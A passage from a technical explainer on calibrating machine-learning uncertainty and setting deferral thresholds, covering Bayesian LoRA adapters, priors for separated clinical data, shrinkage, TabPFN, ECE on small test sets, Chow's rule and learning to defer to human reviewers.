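Here $W_{\text{pre}}$ is the frozen matrix, $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share a small dimension $r$. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix and $r=8$, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained models are often fairly well calibrated but tend to become overconfident after such training, especially on small data sets.

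Bayesian adapters put a distribution over $A$, $B$ or both and leave the original weights fixed. They can represent uncertainty about the new task, but none about what the model learned before. There are two original designs:

- **Laplace-LoRA**, by Yang and colleagues, trains an ordinary adapter and then fits a Laplace approximation to its weights.
- **BLoB**, by Wang and colleagues, uses Bayes by Backprop to learn means and variances while the adapter trains.

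At prediction time, both methods can draw several adapters and average the answers, which requires running the large model several times. Lin and colleagues' version learns a more flexible distribution in a smaller space. They report that it needs about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA and reduces ECE by up to 84% in their own tests.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports figures for BLoB and a related method, C-LoRA, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The average ECE over six familiar tasks was 0.047 for BLoB and 0.089 for C-LoRA. On two slightly different tasks, the methods were almost equal, at 0.061 and 0.063. On two very different tasks, the ECE rose to 0.136 for BLoB and 0.284 for C-LoRA, and their accuracy fell below 50%. Calibration still got much worse under a large shift, even though these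 methods learn a distribution over the adapter.

Alternatives that need less compute should be tested the same way. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of input, compares Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and a smaller variational method called ScalaBL with temperature scaling and ensembles of separately trained adapters. An adapter ensemble saves memory because it needs only one copy of the frozen model. But its members share nearly all their weights, so they may disagree as little as the DistilBERT ensembles did. Temperature scaling needs only one run of the model per case, so a Bayesian adapter has to be clearly better to justify the extra computation. An advantage seems most likely under distribution shift, where Lin and colleagues note that corrections fitted after training often become less effective.

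### Cost and calibration compared

For the first six methods, the table gives Seligmann and colleagues' signed errors on clean CIFAR-10 images and under the heaviest corruption. Negative values mean overconfidence. The figures for temperature scaling and BLoB are unsigned ECEs from other tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the rest.

| Method | Cost compared with one ordinary network | Familiar data | Under shift |
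|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Same | −0.045 | −0.217 |
| Last-layer Laplace | One more pass over the training data; repeated runs of the last layer | −0.040 | −0.203 |
| Mean-field variational | About 5 times the training; several runs per case | −0.046 | −0.268 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No extra training; several runs per case | +0.007 | −0.141 |
| SWAG | Little extra training, more storage; several runs per case | +0.042 | −0.012 |
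| Deep ensemble of $N$ networks | $N$ times the training and prediction | +0.003 | −0.075 |
| Temperature scaling | One number to fit on held-out cases | 0.004 on chest X-rays, down from 0.006 | Gets worse, according to Gillis and Trappenberg |
| BLoB adapter | Means and variances for a small adapter; several runs per case | 0.047 over six language tasks | 0.136 over two very different tasks |

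## Calibration when data are scarce

Most of the networks compared so far were trained on tens of thousands of examples. A hospital that builds its own risk model may have data on a few hundred patients, only a few dozen of them ill. Averaging over the posterior changes predictions most when data are this scarce, as it did for the five well patients. But the predictions then also depend heavily on the prior, and there are few cases to check them against.

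### Perfectly separated data

Logistic regression is the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome. With a single blood reading $x$ and no constant term, it gives the probability of illness as

$$p(\text{ill} \mid x, b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-bx}}$$

where $b$ is a weight learned from data. Suppose a clinic has three well patients with a reading of −0.5 and three ill patients with a reading of +0.5. Each patient then contributes the same factor to the likelihood:

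$$L(b) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-b/2}}\right)^6$$

At $b=4$ the model gives each patient's actual outcome a probability of 88%, and the likelihood is 0.47. At $b=10$ the probability is 99.3% and the likelihood is 0.96. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as $b$ grows, so no finite weight maximizes it. The predicted risk for any reading above zero also approaches 100%, even for a reading of 0.1, which is much closer to the midpoint than to any patient's reading the clinic has seen.

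Statisticians call this *complete separation*. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2008) describes it as a common problem, even with large samples and few predictors. A prior on $b$ solves it by making very large weights improbable. The table gives the predictive probability of illness for two new patients, averaged over the posterior:

| Prior on $b$ | Reading of 0.5 | Reading of 0.1 |
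|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 77% | 57% |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 | 92% | 65% |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 93% | 73% |
| Normal, standard deviation 20 | 98% | 82% |
| None (maximum likelihood) | 100% | 100% |

All four priors keep the probabilities below 100%, but the estimates for the second patient range from 57% to 82%. A system that deferred every case with an estimated risk between 20% and 80% would send this patient to a doctor under three of the priors and make the decision itself under the fourth.

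Which estimate is calibrated depends on how strongly real blood tests predict illness, and six patients provide little evidence about that. The little they provide favours near-certainty, because the data are almost six times as probable under the widest normal prior as under the narrowest. A clinic that used these six patients to choose its prior would therefore restore much of the confidence that the prior was meant to reduce.

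The Cauchy prior in the table is the default that the 2008 paper recommends for readings rescaled to a standard deviation of 0.5, as they are here. It belongs to the Student-t family, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) notes that heavier tails make these priors more attractive when the prior should carry only weak information. In the simplest setting, using the default resembles adding half an ill patient and half a well one to the data, while the uniform prior adds one of each. The default did better than normal and Laplace priors in cross-validation on a collection of data sets, which makes it a good starting point, though it can still be wrong for a particular clinic.

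### Clinical risk models built on small samples

Clinical risk models rarely separate their data completely, but they show a milder form of the same overconfidence. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* explains that a model fitted to too few patients tends to predict risks that are too extreme for new patients. Researchers often measure this with the *calibration slope*, which relates the true log odds to the predicted log odds. A slope of 1 is ideal. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% to a true risk of 25%.

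The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls the model's weights towards zero. The simplest kind multiplies them all by the same number between 0 and 1. *Ridge regression* penalizes the squares of the weights, which amounts to finding the most probable weights under a normal prior. Fully Bayesian versions also use a prior, but they average predictions over the possible weights instead of using only the most probable ones.

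*Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* tested several of these methods on penile cancer data from 128 patients, with 25 events and nine predictors. All the shrinkage methods gave better calibration than maximum likelihood. Of the two Bayesian methods, the one that searches for the useful predictors was well calibrated, but the Bayesian lasso shrank the weights somewhat too much when there were only three events per predictor. Ridge regression also shrank them too much.

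*Think before you shrink* (2023) found one reason for such errors by testing models of a continuous outcome on samples of 50 cases. Ridge regression and a Bayesian model with one shared level of shrinkage both pulled the predictions too close together because they shrank the strong effect of body mass index along with the weak effects of the other predictors. A Bayesian model that learned a separate level of shrinkage for each predictor largely avoided this, but its calibration slopes were still typically off by 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 for ordinary regression without shrinkage.

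These results describe performance over many samples, but a hospital has only one. In the simulations of *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), shrinkage brought the median calibration slope close to 1, but in small samples the slope varied so much between data sets that much of the benefit was lost. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, point to the difficulty of estimating the amount of shrinkage from the same few patients. Better tuning would not fully solve this. In the simulations of *To tune or not to tune* (2021), even a hypothetical analyst who knew every patient's true risk would have chosen very different ridge penalties for different samples.

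Tuning shrinkage by cross-validation fails for the six separated patients. Cross-validation leaves out each patient in turn, fits the model to the other five and predicts the one left out. The five are still perfectly separated, so a model without shrinkage makes each prediction with near-certainty and is right every time. Cross-validation would therefore choose no shrinkage, even though separated data need it. For this reason, *To tune or not to tune* warns against accepting seemingly perfect predictions in typical clinical studies.

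Small samples also make estimates of individual risk unstable. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes an early study in which Altman and Andersen refitted a survival model to resampled sets of patients, choosing the predictors again each time. The intervals for each patient's risk were much wider than those from the original model alone. A deferral system acts on these estimates, so two equally good samples from the same hospital could lead it to defer decisions about different patients.

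Overall, some shrinkage is clearly better than none on small clinical samples, and a well-chosen Bayesian prior is a good way to get it, but neither guaranteed that any particular model would be well calibrated.

### Neural networks that become less uncertain with less data

If a classifier has seen too few cases, its epistemic uncertainty should be high, and a system that defers on epistemic uncertainty should hand most cases to people. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether neural networks behave this way. Nobody knows the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the prior, so they checked only its direction. They proposed two principles:

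- **Data principle:** epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows.
- **Size principle:** epistemic uncertainty should rise as the model grows, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways.

Bayesian linear regression obeys both. With $k$ uncorrelated predictors, $n$ cases, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ for each weight, the epistemic part of the predictive variance is

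$$\frac{k}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/\sigma^2}$$

which rises with $k$ and falls with $n$.

Fellaji and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. They used between 0.5% and 100% of the available training images, and each larger training set included all the images from the smaller ones. The data sets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. For CIFAR-10, the networks received features from a larger pretrained network instead of raw pixels. The methods included deep ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs per case, and evidential learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. They also combined dropout with label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less extreme probabilities.

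They measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, averaged over the test set. The table shows how often it fell when they moved to the next larger training set, and how often it fell when they moved to the next smaller network. Both figures should be 100%.

| Method | More data: MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Smaller network: MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% | 0% | 17% | 15% |
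| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidential learning | 92% | 88% | 92% | 6% | 15% | 6% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% |

The last row shows the proposed remedy. On CIFAR-10, adding data lowered the deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty in only 41.67% of steps, so the uncertainty rose more often than it fell. The existing methods violated the size principle in almost every case, with larger networks showing less epistemic uncertainty than smaller ones trained on the same images.

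Fellaji and colleagues blame poor approximation of the posterior, because random variation in training determines which networks the ensemble contains. They prove that under an exact posterior, mutual information cannot rise on average as independent cases are added, and they conclude that the measure itself is sound. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the proof averages over data distributed as the model predicts, and real data can be distributed differently.

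A wrong prior can break the data principle even when the posterior is exact. The Beta(1,19) prior from the earlier examples has a mean risk of 5% and a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, which serves here as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Observing one ill patient raises the standard deviation to 6.3 points, while observing one well patient lowers it only to 4.5. If half of all patients are ill, the first observation will therefore increase the uncertainty on average. The failures on CIFAR-10 could likewise come partly from the priors implied by the training methods.

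The size principle has weaker support. Its proof compares a large model with a weighted average of smaller ones, and Fellaji and colleagues admit that this is of little help in comparing two particular networks. They also say they do not know why epistemic uncertainty collapses in large networks.

Their remedy starts from the lack of disagreement among networks trained on little data. Each network in a *conflictual ensemble* slightly favours a class of its own. The network assigned to class $c$ minimizes

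$$L_c(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\log p(y \mid x,\theta) + \lambda \log p(c \mid x,\theta)\big]$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, this has the same effect as adding one invented example of class $c$ for every 20 real examples. With ten classes, the ensemble needs ten networks, whose predictions agree where the real data are clear and disagree where the data provide little information.

The conflictual ensemble satisfied both principles in nearly every step. Its calibration error was lower than the ordinary ensemble's on CIFAR-10 (0.019 compared with 0.044) and SVHN (0.016 compared with 0.035), but slightly higher on MNIST. These errors are averaged over all network and training set sizes, and they are calculated across every class instead of only the top one.

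Deferral, however, requires an uncertainty score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the conflictual ensemble did not improve that separation. Fellaji and colleagues paired wrong predictions with right ones and compared their epistemic uncertainty. The wrong prediction had the higher uncertainty in 74.8% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 82.6% on SVHN with the ordinary ensemble, compared with 74.1% and 78.2% with the conflictual ensemble. Unlike posterior uncertainty, the conflictual ensemble's disagreement would not disappear entirely with unlimited data, because the invented examples grow in proportion to the real ones.

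Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 image networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 in a companion study, *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. With more than about a thousand training images, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, but with fewer, it rose as the set grew. With the smallest training sets, correctly and incorrectly classified images had nearly the same uncertainty, so deferring the most uncertain images would have been little better than choosing at random.

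They then tested simpler networks on unfamiliar images. Large networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images assigned lower epistemic uncertainty to photographs of house numbers than to the familiar test images. A hospital that trains a large network on little data could get the same reversal, and unfamiliar scans would then seem safer to automate than familiar ones.

### TabPFN

Another approach avoids the posterior over weights and trains a network to output predictive probabilities directly. The best-known example is TabPFN, a network for tables in which each row is a case and each column a measurement. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain it as approximate Bayesian inference. Its developers proceed as follows:

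1. Draw a random rule for generating data from a prior. The rules are graphs in which each variable depends on some of the others through a small neural network or decision tree, plus noise.
2. Use the rule to generate a data set, and hide the outcomes of some of its rows.
3. Give the network the complete rows and train it, by log loss, to predict the hidden outcomes.
4. Repeat for about 130 million synthetic data sets.

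Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, the best prediction in step 3 is the Bayesian predictive probability under the prior in step 1. A network that learned the task perfectly would therefore return that probability for any data set. A user supplies a table of labelled patients and the data for a new patient, and gets a probability for the new patient without training a model.

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, trained a small network of this type on sequences of yes-or-no outcomes whose rates came from a uniform prior. In the five-patient example, where all five patients were well, the ideal output for that network is 1/7, which it can learn to produce without being given Bayes' rule.

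TabPFN's probabilities are calibrated on average over the synthetic data sets used to train it, to the extent that training succeeded. On a real table, calibration also depends on whether the rules that generated the synthetic data resemble the process that produced the table. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives a limit of 1,000 rows for the original version and a million for the version released in May 2026. The newer version offers temperature scaling as an optional correction, so its developers evidently expect some real tables to need it.

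Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a prior over functions, and its kernel is a formula that sets how smooth those functions are. All their tests were regression problems, so they measured the quality of 95% intervals instead of class probabilities. Their score, where lower is better, is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it.

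The table shows results for two artificial problems with little noise. Buckling has four inputs, some of them categorical, and this version of Griewank has ten. All figures are medians over 20 training sets, in units of the outcome's standard deviation.

| Problem | Training cases | Method | Typical error | Interval width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling | 40 | Gaussian process | 0.174 | 0.044 | 1.523 | 1.567 |
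| Buckling | 40 | TabPFN | 0.419 | 0.655 | 0.001 | 0.656 |
| Buckling | 160 | Gaussian process | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
| Buckling | 160 | TabPFN | 0.097 | 0.153 | 0.002 | 0.155 |
| Griewank | 100 | Gaussian process | 0.011 | 0.111 | 0.000 | 0.111 |
| Griewank | 100 | TabPFN | 0.512 | 2.270 | 0.190 | 2.460 |
| Griewank | 400 | Gaussian process | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| Griewank | 400 | TabPFN | 0.100 | 0.444 | 0.024 | 0.469 |

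With 40 Buckling cases, the Gaussian process predicted more accurately than TabPFN but was badly overconfident. Its penalty of 1.523 means that the true values lay outside its intervals by an average of 0.038, nearly the width of an interval. On Griewank, TabPFN's errors were almost 50 times as large as the Gaussian process's, but its intervals were wide enough to reflect most of this error. In a deferral system, the Gaussian process's failure would be more dangerous because the system would automate cases based on intervals that are far too narrow. TabPFN's failure would mostly create extra work for reviewers.

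Neither method was better overall, and the results depended largely on how well each prior suited the problem. The Gaussian process's default kernel happened to suit Griewank. Johnson and colleagues greatly improved the Gaussian process's results on two other artificial problems, where it had done poorly, by changing the kernel. On the two real data sets, TabPFN scored better for aircraft elevator control with 180 training cases (1.59 compared with 2.06, where lower is better), and the Gaussian process scored better for a simulated robot arm with 320 (0.97 compared with 1.20).

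**Classification.** Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, tested class probabilities, which are closer to what a deferral system uses. They used pretrained networks to convert images, texts and sound recordings into lists of numbers, then gave these to TabPFN 2.5 and eight other classifiers. Over 22,820 test runs on 14 data sets, TabPFN had the best average rank on both log loss and ECE. The table shows some results for tasks with ten classes.

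| Classifier | Accuracy, 5 or 20 examples per class | Log loss, 5 or 20 per class | ECE, 5 or 20 per class | ECE, 400 or 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 78.3% | 0.64 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Logistic regression | 81.2% | 0.77 | 0.089 | 0.022 |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.4% | 2.55 | 0.063 | 0.033 |
| Random forest | 76.6% | 1.05 | 0.274 | 0.142 |
| Linear support vector machine | 79.8% | 1.02 | 0.325 | 0.036 |

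TabPFN's calibration advantage over logistic regression was large with few examples and almost disappeared with many, as one would expect if the benefit comes from averaging over possible rules. The comparison between the last two columns is rough, because smaller data sets dropped out of the larger settings. When data were scarcest, with five examples per class, TabPFN was better calibrated but less accurate. Over tasks with two, five or ten classes, it was right 74.2% of the time and logistic regression 78.7%.

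Temperature scaling closed the ECE gap when there were at least 100 examples per class, although TabPFN still had the lower log loss. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues did not run that comparison with five or 20 examples. But a single temperature can sometimes work with little data. When they adapted a sound-recognition network to spoken digits with 50 examples per class, the network was right 98% of the time but never more than 25% confident. Fitting a temperature on a fifth of those examples reduced its ECE from 0.795 to 0.016. None of these tests involved distribution shift, so they do not establish how TabPFN would behave at a new hospital.

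Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, found that when TabPFN has only a few cases to learn from, its estimates can depend heavily on which cases they are. They drew 20 samples of 100 rows from 8,754 measurements of how mutations affect protein stability, and used TabPFN 2.6 to predict the effect of the same mutation from each sample. It predicted greater stability with six of the samples and lower stability with the other 14. A model fitted to all the data predicted slightly lower stability.

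Shi and colleagues also found that the estimates were often biased when the sample was small, as expected for a method that relies on its prior. Across seven real tasks, intervals that allowed only for variation between samples contained the reference value 61% to 84% of the time, against a target of 95%. Adding a margin for bias raised this to between 97% and 100%, but the intervals were then about twice as wide as ideal ones. These findings do not contradict the good ECE results, because the intervals are for an average outcome rather than a single patient's. They reflect the limit explained earlier, that Bayesian calibration holds only on average over the prior.

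**Separating noise from ignorance.** TabPFN outputs only total uncertainty. Fortini and colleagues recover the epistemic part by adding the labelled cases one at a time and recording how much the prediction moves. If $\Delta_k$ is the change after case $k$, their estimate of the epistemic variance is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2 \Delta_k^2$$

The formula is an approximation for large samples. For five well patients under the uniform prior, it gives a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, while the exact posterior gives 12.4. Simulations with TabPFN show a similar shortfall at larger sample sizes. With 200 cases, bands meant to contain an entire true curve 95% of the time did so 88%, 68% and 48% of the time on three kinds of data. With 1,000 cases, they did so between 96% and 100% of the time.

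In two of the classification examples, points far from all the training data had high total uncertainty but low epistemic uncertainty. A deferral rule for TabPFN that used only epistemic uncertainty could therefore automate decisions about the patients least like those in the training data, whereas a rule based on total uncertainty would defer those decisions to a person.

### Small test sets

A hospital with few patients for training usually has few for testing as well, and ECE is unreliable on small test sets. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has 150 test cases, sorted into 15 bins of ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the average confidence and the true accuracy be 80% in every bin. The classifier should then get eight cases right per bin, but chance will make it seven in some bins and nine or ten in others. If $X$ is the number right, the average gap is

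$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{X}{10} - 0.8\right| = 0.097, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(10,\, 0.8)$$

ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so the gaps cannot cancel. The measured ECE is therefore about 0.10 on average, although the true calibration error is zero. The size of this illusion depends on the number of cases and bins:

| Test cases | Bins | Average ECE with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
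| 150 | 15 | 0.097 |
| 150 | 5 | 0.057 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 0.032 |
| 15,000 | 15 | 0.010 |

Fewer bins reduce the illusion but let real errors cancel within a bin, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) studied this trade-off by simulating data with a known true calibration error, using curves fitted to a CIFAR-10 network. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size.

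The same noise can hide real overconfidence. If the classifier above were 90% confident in every bin but 80% accurate, its ECE would average 0.121, only 0.024 more than the perfectly calibrated classifier's. Chance alone moves the ECE by about 0.02 from one test set to another. The signed calibration error works better here because its standard error with 150 cases is about 3 percentage points. A 10-point gap would usually be visible unless overconfidence in some cases and underconfidence in others cancelled out.

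The same caution applies to some of the figures above. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used at most 1,000 test cases for each ten-class task. With that many cases, 15 equal bins and 80% accuracy throughout, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.04. The chance error in their study was probably smaller, because outcomes vary less when confidence is near 100%, but part of TabPFN's 0.047 may still be noise. Their ranking of the classifiers is more reliable than the individual values because they tested every classifier on the same cases.

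The cases that matter most for deferral are the ones the system would decide by itself, and a small test set may contain very few of them. If 20 test cases have confidence above the threshold for automatic decisions and the classifier gets all 20 right, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

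## Setting a deferral threshold from costs and probabilities

Whether a 14% error rate is tolerable depends on how much harm each error would cause and how well a doctor would do on the same cases. A threshold for automatic decisions should be based on both.

### The argument for deferral

Kendall and Gal began their 2017 paper with two failures. In May 2016, an assisted driving system had its first fatal crash after it mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. In the other, an image classifier labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Kendall and Gal argued that if the algorithms had assigned high uncertainty to these predictions, the systems might have made better decisions and would probably have avoided disaster. They did not test either system, so this is a conjecture.

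*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the same danger in medicine, where a classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for human inspection. It proposes that a model facing unfamiliar data should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. It also notes that there may be no time to ask. Kendall and Gal's network, for example, processed an image in 150 milliseconds, but estimating epistemic uncertainty with 50 dropout runs often made it 50 times slower. Each image then took about 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 200 metres.

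A medical scan can usually wait for a doctor. For decisions like this, the argument is that the system reports its uncertainty, hands the uncertain cases to a person, and so causes less harm than it would alone. It rests on four premises:

1. **Probabilities match frequencies.** Of the patients given a 1% risk, about 1% are ill.
2. **Errors gather among the uncertain cases.** Otherwise the reviewer sees the wrong patients.
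3. **The threshold reflects the costs.** These include the costs of both kinds of error and of the review itself.
4. **The reviewer does better on what is deferred.** Handing over a case helps only if the person's decision is better than the system's by enough to justify the cost of asking.

Kendall and Gal provided some evidence for the second premise. As they removed the most uncertain pixels, precision on the remaining pixels rose steadily. Calibration does not guarantee this result, because, as Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks its cases.

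The third premise is hard to satisfy with a raw uncertainty score. Kendall and Gal trained one depth-estimation network on a quarter of a set of photographs and another on the full set. The first had an average epistemic variance of 7.73 on familiar test images, while the second had 4.87 on images from an unrelated data set. A cut-off of 6 would therefore flag typical familiar images for the first network and pass typical unfamiliar ones for the second. A calibrated probability of illness means the same thing whichever model produces it, and multiplying it by the cost of an error gives an expected cost.

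### Chow's rule

The standard way to turn probabilities into a deferral rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats recognition as a problem of minimizing expected cost, with weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each decision.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and a deferral costs $d$. If the system chooses class $c$, it is wrong with probability $1-p_c$, so its best choice is the likeliest class, at an expected cost of $1-\max_c p_c$. Deferral is cheaper when

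$$\max_c p_c < 1-d$$

With $d = 0.1$, the system defers every case in which its confidence is below 90%. With two classes, confidence never falls below 50%, so deferral is never worthwhile if $d$ is above 0.5. If the probabilities are right, the rule gives the lowest possible average cost because it picks the action with the lowest expected cost in every case.

Chow also considered how to make as few errors as possible while deferring a fixed share of cases. The same kind of threshold achieves this. If a system decides a case at 80% confidence and defers one at 95%, swapping the two leaves the number of deferrals unchanged and reduces the expected number of errors by 0.15. Once the system defers its least confident cases, no swap can reduce expected errors further. A clinic can therefore set its threshold according to how many scans its doctors have time to read, though the threshold then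 reflects staffing instead of harm.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper, but Chow had already minimized expected cost in his 1957 paper.

### When errors have different costs

Chow's simplest rule treats all errors alike, which rarely suits medicine. Suppose that missing an illness costs 1,000, treating a healthy patient costs 100 and a review costs 10, in any common unit. If the reviewer is always right, a patient with a probability $p$ of illness has these expected costs:

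| Action | Cost if ill | Cost if well | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear automatically | 1,000 | 0 | $1000p$ |
| Treat automatically | 0 | 100 | $100(1-p)$ |
| Defer to a perfect reviewer | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Clearing a patient has a lower expected cost than review when $1000p < 10$, so the system should clear patients with $p$ below 1%. Treating has a lower expected cost than review when $100(1-p) < 10$, so it should treat patients with $p$ above 90%. It should defer everyone in between. The range for clearing is narrower than the range for treating because a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

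Review saves the most for patients near the risk at which the system, without a reviewer, would switch from clearing to treating. That switch occurs where $1000p = 100(1-p)$, at a risk of 1/11, or about 9%. Either action has an expected cost of about 91 there, so a review saves 81. For a patient at 50%, the most ambiguous case, automatic treatment has an expected cost of 50, so a review saves only 40. A clinic with too few doctors should therefore send them the patient at 9% first, but a rule based on entropy or on closeness to 50% would send them the patient at 50%.

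In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a 10% threshold that ignored costs left the system to decide the cases of 800 patients with a 2% risk. With the costs above, clearing these patients would cost 16,000, while sending them to a perfect reviewer would cost 8,000. The other 200 patients have a 42% risk. Both risks fall between 1% and 90%, where deferral costs least, so the system should defer every case even though its predictor is perfectly calibrated. A 10% threshold for clearing patients would make sense if a missed illness cost only 100.

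### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. The expected cost of deferral is then the fee plus the expected cost of those mistakes:

$$10 + 0.10 \cdot 1000p + 0.05 \cdot 100(1-p) = 15 + 95p$$

Setting this equal to $1000p$ gives a lower threshold of $15/905$, or about 1.7%. Setting it equal to $100(1-p)$ gives an upper threshold of $85/195$, or about 44%.

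The upper threshold drops so far because reviewing a patient who is probably ill creates a chance of missing the illness. At a risk of 60%, automatic treatment costs 40 and a review costs 72. The band narrows further as the reviewer misses more:

| Reviewer | Clear below | Treat above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0% | 90% |
| Misses 10% of the ill, flags 5% of the healthy | 1.7% | 44% |
| Misses 30%, flags 5% | 2.1% | 22% |
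| Misses 50%, flags 5% | 3.0% | 14% |

With these costs, review is still worth paying for in some cases even when the reviewer misses half of the ill patients. But a system that assumed a perfect reviewer would defer many patients it should treat. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same at every level of risk. Deferred cases may be harder than average, so a hospital should measure the error rates on those cases and not on its whole caseload. (How real reviewers behave when a system hands them cases is a separate question.)

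### What miscalibration costs

Now suppose the system gives a group of patients a 0.5% risk of illness when 3% of them are ill. It clears them all, calculating an average cost of 5 per patient when the true average is 30. A perfect review would have cost 10 per patient, and the imperfect reviewer above would have cost about 18. Of every 1,000 such patients the system sends home, 30 are ill, rather than the five its probabilities imply.

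The opposite error, overestimating risk, costs less. If the system gives patients a 3% risk and only 0.5% are ill, a perfect review costs 10 per patient, while clearing them automatically would have an expected cost of 5. Each unnecessary review therefore wastes 5, compared with 20 for each wrongly automated clearance.

Miscalibration changes the decision only if it moves a case across a threshold. If patients given a 0.2% risk actually have a 0.8% risk, the estimate is too low by a factor of four, but clearing them still has the lowest expected cost. ECE does not distinguish errors that change the decision from those that don't. A group given a 0.5% risk with a true rate of 3% adds only 0.01 to the ECE, even if it makes up 40% of all patients.

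Errors this close to zero are also hard to detect. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of automatically cleared patients are ill, a hospital needs to follow up about 300 of them and find that none are ill. If one is ill, it needs to follow up about 470.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, one of several ways to handle such estimates.

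### Learning to defer

The thresholds above use one pair of error rates for the reviewer, but a radiologist might be much better at spotting fractures than early tumours. Suppose the system is 80% confident about two scans, and the radiologist would be right 95% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. A fixed threshold would defer both scans or neither, although only the first should go to the radiologist.

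*Learning to defer* trains the deferral rule on the reviewer's own record. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when

$$P(\text{reviewer is right} \mid x) \ \ge\ \max_c\, p(c \mid x)$$

If the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, the left side is constant and the rule becomes Chow's, with $d$ equal to the reviewer's error rate. Learning to defer can therefore improve on a well-chosen threshold only if the reviewer's accuracy varies from case to case, or if training the classifier and the deferral rule together produces a better classifier.

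Their method gives a classifier with $K$ classes one extra output for deferral. The $K+1$ outputs are positive and sum to one. For each training case, the loss is the negative log of the output for the true class, plus, if the reviewer was right, the negative log of the deferral output. Suppose two diagnoses have probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the reviewer is right on 90% of such cases. The loss is lowest when the outputs are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.9, or 37%, 16% and 47%. Deferral has the largest output, so the system defers, as the rule requires.

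Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets a small classifier focus on cases the reviewer handles poorly. In 200 simulated problems, each with two groups of cases and a reviewer skilled on one of them, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the two parts separately and deferring to whichever was more confident. On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 training images, accuracy was 70.1% with joint training and 62.3% with separate training. With the full training set, the average advantage was only about one percentage point.

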